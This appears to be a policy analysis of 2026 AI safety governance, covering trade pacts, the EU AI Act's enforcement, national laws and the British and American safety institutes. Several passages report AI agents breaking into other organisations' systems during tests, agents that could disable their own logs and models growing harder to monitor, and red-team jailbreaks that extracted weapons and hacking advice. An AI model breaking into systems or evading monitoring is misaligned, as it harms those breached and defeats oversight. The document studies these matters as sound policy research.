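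Later descriptions of the agreement do not support ITU's claim. Before the talks formally ended, JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, described the provisions on emerging technologies as cooperation and sharing of good practice, without binding obligations. When negotiators finished in June, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI only as an example of emerging technologies, which it listed between competition policy and the movement of skilled workers. The treaty's final wording would settle the matter, but it was still not public in June, according to WiredGov. ITU's claim is best treated as an early hope until an article in the treaty is shown to require common safeguards.

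DEFA protects source code, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*. If JETRO is right about AI, the agreement may combine a firm limit on inspecting software with a soft promise to cooperate on AI governance. How much this matters depends on the exceptions. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the agreement allows exceptions for concerns such as privacy and national security, but he was talking about data flows.

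In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies, recommended that ASEAN's negotiators use wording based partly on two earlier agreements, DEPA and the trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP. The CPTPP's source-code clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. If the negotiators followed that clause, a regulator could still demand the code of an AI system that runs a power grid, though perhaps not that of a popular chatbot.

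### What "security" means in Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led grouping, produces political declarations that no court or trade panel can enforce. It covers chips, critical minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and its founding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy systems essential to "mutual security and prosperity", but its main concern is the reliable supply of technology. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) likewise presents EU membership as a way to make supply chains secure and resilient.

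Ten governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. The version in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) uses the word "security" 13 times and "safety" not at all. The declaration protects sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, from hostile actors who might steal or acquire it. It also protects the infrastructure that the AI industry depends on, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

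All 13 uses concern the security of countries, their people, their economies or their supply chains, and none concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intended. The declaration comes closest to AI safety when it mentions the "misuse" of sensitive technologies, which could include using a model to design a weapon. But it contains no commitments to evaluations, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms. One of its five proposed working groups would cover "SI security and resilience", where SI means super intelligence, or AI. That group could take up model testing, but another would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

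Protecting technology from theft helps with safety in one respect, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's monitoring. However, a model that nobody can steal may still help a paying customer plan a cyberattack, or may escape its operators' control. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the San Francisco Declaration is mostly about security rather than safety.

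A separate Pax Silica text from June 2026 is more likely to weaken safety rules. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement has no legal force, so a signatory could still introduce binding tests later, but opponents at home or in Washington could cite the statement against doing so.

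Some governments that joined Pax Silica have also supported AI safety elsewhere. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland, the Netherlands and Norway as members, and all three signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026. They may prefer to discuss supply chains in one forum and model evaluations in another. The United States, the most powerful member of Pax Silica, did not sign the declaration.

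Pax Silica could become useful for safety because its members control much of the supply chain for advanced chips. Belfield's proposal to supply these chips only to countries that follow safety rules would need such a coalition and records of where the chips go. According to Brookings, the State Department is offering grants for a platform to certify and speed up shipments of chips, minerals and AI equipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform's purpose is commercial, but governments could use its records to enforce safety conditions if they agreed on any.

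## Binding AI safety rules made within digital regulation

The EU's AI Act is the strongest counter-example to the claim that broad digital regulation dilutes safety. Most of it concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, medical devices and chatbots, and its first article lists promoting the uptake of AI among its purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect the risks of severe misuse or loss of control, a power the first AI safety institutes never had.

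The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject far more urgent. Because legislators were already discussing a general AI bill, they could add duties for frontier models to it without starting a new one.

### Duties on the most capable models

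The strictest duties on model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could significantly affect health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread through the many products built on them.

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A common estimate is

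training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be over the EU's threshold but under the 10²⁶ that California and South Korea use.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model may be unusually good at something harmful. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Openly published models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. Developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General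 FAQ*.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail. Its safety and security chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers set out in advance how they will measure each risk and what level they will accept, then report to the AI Office on how a model compares with those levels. The chapter also covers how AI systems might collude with each other, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers especially relevant to agents. An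 initial report is due within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

The code is much more specific than any summit declaration, but it still has gaps. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that it gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management. Each developer also chooses its own limits within the code's rules, so two companies could reach different conclusions about similar models.

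The code's legal effect is also weaker than *Regulating AI Agents* claims. The paper says that following it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission would assume a developer is obeying the law. The European Commission's *Article 53* reserves that presumption for formal European standards, and lets developers use the code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. Those who do not sign must show another adequate way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, but Meta had not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

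### Powers and fines since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained three main powers over model developers, which Christoph describes as a sequence. It can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Developers must then provide access, which can include access to the source code that trade agreements often protect. Finally, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

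The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding. Suppose it finds that an AI agent can disable its own activity logs, and the developer offers to store the logs on a separate system. If the Commission accepts, it can make the commitment binding and close the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure, so officials can draw on experience with other industries.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring an order.

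### The AI Office

The AI Office is a directorate within DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Under the law, any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the Office can draw on the full powers of the EU's executive. But it has no legal independence from the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States.

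The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One deals with AI safety, another with regulation and compliance, and the other four with research and robotics, innovation policy, health, and uses of AI for social good. The office also advises businesses on adopting AI and supports a strategy to spread it among smaller firms. A similar mix of duties caused trouble at the Minerals Management Service, although the AI Office does not depend on revenue from the companies it supervises.

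The safety unit was one of six in the AI Office but had roughly 29% of its staff. Before the new powers took effect, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds.

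The safety and regulation units together employed 71 people around the start of enforcement, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Filling them all would increase the two units' staff by about 56%. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) reserves the posts for enforcing the Act. The multitask model suggests that safety needs this kind of protection in a mixed body.

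The protection is limited, however, because the posts depend on the EU's next budgets and the contracts initially last one year, extendable up to six. The job advertisement is for specialists in loss of control and dangerous weapons, as well as lawyers who have worked on competition or product safety. It does not divide the posts between the two units. The lawyers' skills are an advantage of placing AI safety within digital regulation, because a new safety institute would have to recruit investigators from scratch.

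Staff numbers may still be too low. Christoph cites the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain wants strict enforcement, so its figure is an advocate's estimate, but 111 people across two units would fall well short of it even if they all worked on these models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole.

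### The first months of enforcement

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance, and also covered copyright.

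Officials have so far pursued both published summaries and safeguards against bioterrorism, although the multitask model predicts that they will concentrate on summaries, which are easier to check. The number of companies contacted is a poor measure of the effort put into each, because few companies build models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports that developers of those models had to answer extra questions on their duties under Article 55 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

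The AI Office had urgent cases from the start. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies about these and other incidents. Virkkunen said that they had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

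The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are good questions about loss of control from a digital department with many other jobs. But they came more than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as only a possible next step. No fine under these powers was publicly known by late November.

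### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

The law may not fully cover the incidents that prompted the questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the law applies to models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, it could argue that the Act did not apply to the test.

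The Commission has two replies. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, a requirement that would mean little if the law did not apply before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's systems is operating in those conditions. OpenAI could answer that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, not an accident. A developer that already sells the model has a much weaker defence, because the exclusion ends once the model is on the market.

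The definition of a serious incident is also a problem, because it may not cover a break-in that steals data but damages nothing. It includes death, serious injury, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's reporting rules explicitly cover serious cybersecurity breaches, which helps with companies that have signed the code.

These gaps support part of the dilution argument. The Act regulates products entering the EU's market, so its drafters paid less attention to what happens inside a laboratory. But a law written only for frontier models could also exclude internal testing, and legislators could close the gap without moving AI safety to another body.

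### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The wider digital agenda affected the AI Act more directly through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital rules. Its AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers did. It delayed the duties on standalone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

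The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. The Commission's online text marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and it marks nothing in Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, or Article 101, which covers fines. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the main obligations on these models "generally unchanged". DLA Piper stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the Act.

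Simplification therefore weakened safety in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense. Job applicants rejected by biased software will wait 16 months longer for the protections, while OpenAI and Anthropic got no extra time to manage catastrophic risks. Critics of broad digital frameworks usually fear the opposite. The protections were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Omnibus also added protection in the broad sense, including bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

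The model duties remain, but the officials who enforce them now have more work. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If ChatGPT failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine, the complaint would go to the AI Office, which also handles OpenAI's cyber risks. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists exceptions, including systems for courts, police and banks, which national authorities will supervise.

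Supervising models and products together may improve safety, since one team can see how a weakness in a model affects the service people use. It may also leave staff less time for rarer hazards. The safety unit's timesheets would be better evidence of whether that happens than the law is.

The Commission's broad role also exposes AI enforcement to trade disputes. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A commissioner deciding whether to fine OpenAI must expect the same reaction. A separate European safety agency would have faced that pressure too, but its head might have found it easier to ignore than a commissioner whose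 colleagues negotiate tariffs.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also combines promotion with regulation, and the science and technology ministry administers both. The law supports data centres, research and smaller companies, and gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis.

The Korean law requires developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations that also meet other criteria to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. On paper this resembles the EU's approach, but the law names no specific hazards such as biological weapons or loss of control. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That is too small to influence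 a frontier developer's decisions, so the law does better on specificity than on authority.

China's main rules come from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which issued measures on generative AI with six other agencies in 2023. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This gives officials a more direct say before release than the EU's system does.

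The regulator's main job is controlling online content, and the tests reflect this. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it shouldn't answer. Most of the standard's 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or people's rights. China's voluntary safety framework also discusses dangerous weapons and loss of control, but how well a company handles those risks doesn't determine whether it passes the binding assessment.

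China is therefore a better example of dilution than the EU. Its internet regulator has strong powers but applies them mainly to the problems it already knew about. The 2023 measures also exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an escape during an internal test.

### Laws written for frontier developers

California took the narrow approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies most fully to those with annual revenue over $500 million. These large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using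 models internally. The EU's law is less clear about internal use.

But California's law is weaker on incidents than its narrow subject suggests. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met either condition. Fines reach $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum for the developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

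New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has its own law for frontier developers.

| Place | Type of law | Main duties on severe risks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
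| EU | General AI law | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | General AI law | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won |
| China | Internet regulator's rules | Security assessment, mostly of content | Set by other laws; officials can also suspend a service |
| California | Frontier law | Publish safety plans, report incidents and internal risks | $1 million per violation |
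| New York, from 2027 | Frontier law | Publish safety plans, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK | None | None specific to frontier models | None |

The narrow laws still rely on institutions with broader responsibilities. In California, developers send incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and New York put its new AI office inside the state's financial regulator. Narrow bills can also face industry opposition. Many technology companies opposed an earlier California frontier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law that passed a year later relies mostly on disclosure.

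State laws are also exposed to federal politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU's AI Act is more durable because changing it requires agreement between the European Parliament and national governments, although the Omnibus shows that they can agree within eight months.

Britain has a leading safety institute but no statute on frontier AI. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not passed a law to do so. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

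That agreement gave Britain better access than the EU's law at first. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the Commission was still discussing access after four or five meetings. The Commission would not say whether it had asked for access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission one of its models, and Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The comparison shows the value of technical expertise and good relations with developers, but the Commission could not yet compel access, and Britain would have no equivalent power if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

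### Whether developers changed their conduct

Little evidence shows that any of these laws made frontier models safer. Companies signed the EU's code and answered the first requests for information, but they can do both without making their models safer. Published safety plans are also poor evidence, because several leading developers had them before the EU's duties began, and others promised them at the Seoul summit in 2024.

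The early warnings to the Commission about the July break-ins are more persuasive. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them when reporting duties already applied and fines were days away, so the law may have encouraged them to report. But both companies also disclosed the incidents publicly, and Hugging Face had strong reasons to reveal its own, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have told the Commission anyway. The break-ins happened almost a year after the EU's risk duties took effect, so those duties did not prevent them, though nobody knows how many other incidents they did prevent.

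Christoph's comparison with EU rules for social media suggests that patience is warranted. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of those rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". On that view, developers are now learning whether they will face consequences for incomplete answers.

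Most of what the Commission knows still comes from the developers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about computing power use and evaluation results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was working on its own secure test environments by September. Once these are running, officials could compare a developer's safety report with their own results and check whether the developer fixes the problems they find.

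## The record of dedicated AI safety bodies

National AI safety institutes were testing frontier models by agreement with developers well before the European Commission gained the power to demand access to those models. The British institute has found weaknesses that companies then tried to fix, and its funding has grown. The American centre started with much the same design, but by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its results.

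### Where the institutes sit in government

An institute with a single task can be part of a department that has a wider remit. The sums in the table cover different periods, and those for Singapore and India fund wider programmes.

| Country | Host | Money | Staff | Power to compel developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | About £66m a year | Roughly 100 | None | By agreement, including Anthropic's Mythos |
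| US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10m a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of the UK's | None | By agreement with five developers |
| Canada | Innovation, science and economic development department | C$50m over five years | Small office that funds outside researchers | None | Not Mythos at its launch |
| Japan | Technology agency under the economy ministry | From its host's budget | About 30 in late 2025 | None | Not Mythos at its launch |
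| South Korea | Research institute under the science ministry | From its host's budget | About 30 planned for 2025 | None, though a law now recognises it | Not Mythos at its launch |
| Singapore | University centre backed by the digital regulator | S$50m to found the centre | University researchers | None | Not Mythos at its launch |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, in the IT ministry | ₹205m for the mission's safety strand | Partner universities | None | Not Mythos at its launch |
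| Australia | Industry, science and resources department | A$29.9m at its founding | Hiring from early 2026 | None | Not Mythos at its launch |

Seven of the eight institutes belong to digital, science, industry or commerce bodies that also promote AI. A dedicated institute therefore differs only in degree from a safety unit inside a digital ministry. The difference depends on whether the staff have their own mandate, budget and head.

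Safety can receive a very small share of a mixed budget. In 2024 India's cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion for the IndiaAI Mission and set aside only 0.2% of it for safe and trusted AI, the strand that later produced the institute. The largest share went to computing power.

The British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. A new AI taskforce in the prime minister's own office will look for ways to use AI for growth. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but its new department also promotes AI, as the old one did.

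The Institute for Government, a British think tank, criticised the break-up. It argued that the science department had only just recovered from its own creation, and that moving responsibilities again would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. Neither side of the dilution debate usually considers this disruption. Staff have less time to test models while they are changing payrolls and managers, whichever department is better for them in the long run.

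Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ in what they count. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre's annual allocation of $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million technology loan to the American total.

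### Two British evaluations

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

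The most demanding test was a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether Mythos would get through a well-defended company's network. It did show that a model could link many separate steps into one attack without a person guiding it, which a test of isolated puzzles would miss.

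The institute's red team, whose members simulate attacks on AI systems, measures how much effort it takes to make a model answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. In one session, four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

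The team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so how long an attack takes matters more than whether it succeeds. In December 2025 the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting biological weapons advice from the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one. Developers had made the attack much slower but had not prevented it. A less skilled attacker might need even longer, but only until someone publishes a working method to copy.

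### The American testing agreements

In May 2026 the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and that experts from other agencies can take part.

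Developers often give the centre versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing only the public version shows how well the refusals work, but a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. The versions with weaker or no safeguards let testers learn what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got past its safeguards.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had also begun work on standards for AI agents and on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. However, the number of evaluations measures only the centre's activity, not whether developers fixed any problems.

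The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA the lead on access to unreleased models. They had 60 days to set up two things.

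The order provides for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Neither provision can be used to create a mandatory licence.

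NIST, which houses the American centre, is only one of the bodies that the three agencies must consult, and the order does not name the centre itself. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that NIST's role was added late. A draft from May had left the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of, out of the consultation. The draft had also allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

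The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected the centre to have a meaningful role in reviews, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. By October the centre did have a part in the testing framework, but consultation gives it no control over which models the government examines or what happens afterwards. Some officials also thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

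The order also covers fewer risks than the centre did. The centre had tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks, whereas the NSA designates models based on cyber capability alone. Under the order, nobody would have to consider whether a model that is average at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens should be covered. The centre could still test such a model by agreement, but outside the new framework.

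Here, AI safety lost ground to the narrower subject of cyber misuse, rather than to adoption or trade, the outcome critics of broad digital frameworks would expect. Cyber misuse gained authority because the agencies that took the lead have far more influence than a small standards office. Biological risks and loss of control stayed with that office, which had lost influence.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but has been kept secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September the administration made a deal with a non-profit that had sued for the documents, but then refused to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration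 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on questions it had seen. That doesn't justify hiding the rules about who gets access and for how long. The companies under examination have seen a draft of those rules that hasn't been shown to the public.

### Whether the tests changed anything

The clearest result of the safety bodies' work is that companies have repaired safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The developers' documents support his account. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. They list none from the American centre. That may understate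 the centre's work, because some of its tests are classified and officials had stopped it from publishing.

Fixing a known weakness is a modest achievement. The red team still finds a way into every model, so each repair probably blocks one method of attack without removing the underlying problem. But the December comparison suggests that developers have made such attacks harder overall. The institute's tests may have contributed to this, along with the companies' own research.

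The effect on releases is much harder to find. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public when the British findings appeared. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle between the Treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff and others close to Trump.

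No binding rule can be confidently traced to an institute's findings. The British institute's results inform the work of regulators and the national cyber agency, and in October 2026 the government was examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute's practice of testing models before release may also have influenced Washington's June order, which reduced the role of the institute's closest counterpart. The Indian Express noted similarities between the American plans and the British approach while the order was still under discussion.

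### Britain's institute after its renaming

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister promised that its work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The government's announcement left out loss of control, which was the topic most at risk.

The institute continued this work. Two months later it published a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. So the new name did not lead to dilution in the narrow sense, but the mandate no longer covers bias, which is a loss under the broad definition.

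The institute's funding also grew. It received £240 million in 2025, the year it was renamed. In October 2026, three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget contained £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, £165 million for biosecurity and £140 million to support British AI companies, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported. Although the government had a strong interest in growth, it gave more new money to these safety measures than to supporting AI companies, but it did so soon after several alarming incidents.

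The institute has survived under three prime ministers from two parties. Its access to models is less secure than its funding. Most leading developers are American, and the British government said in October that the latest models had been evaluated after work with those developers and the US government. Since Washington restricted foreign access in June, Britain may need American consent to test the models it most wants to examine.

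### The American centre after its renamings

The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made it the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, and it renegotiated its agreements with developers to match the administration's priorities. It focused more on national security and foreign models, but continued to test frontier models as it had under President Biden. Its budget stayed at $10 million in fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

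The serious damage came almost a year later:

- In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. This was partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Fall, lasted a few months.
- In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.
- In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

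By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change probably reflects the president's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported that NASA was also hurrying to obey the order.

The timing suggests that an institute's name is a poor guide to its work. The centre kept testing after "safety" was removed from its name, and later stopped speaking publicly without another name change. NIST's advisory consortium of companies and universities dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, but its new task groups cover chemical and biological security and bias in generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

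Supporters of the move to the White House think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An official also blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The argument has some force, because the centre's tests had little effect on the decisions in June, and its staff might have more influence if they worked closer to the decision-makers. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. They have the stronger case as long as the centre cannot publish, because nobody outside the government could tell whether findings had been changed or withheld.

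In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A statute would make it harder for one president to abolish the centre, but the Office of Technology Assessment also had a statute and closed when Congress stopped funding it. Under the bill, developers could still refuse a test.

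### The Network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has no power over its members or over companies, so its main contribution is a shared way of measuring models.

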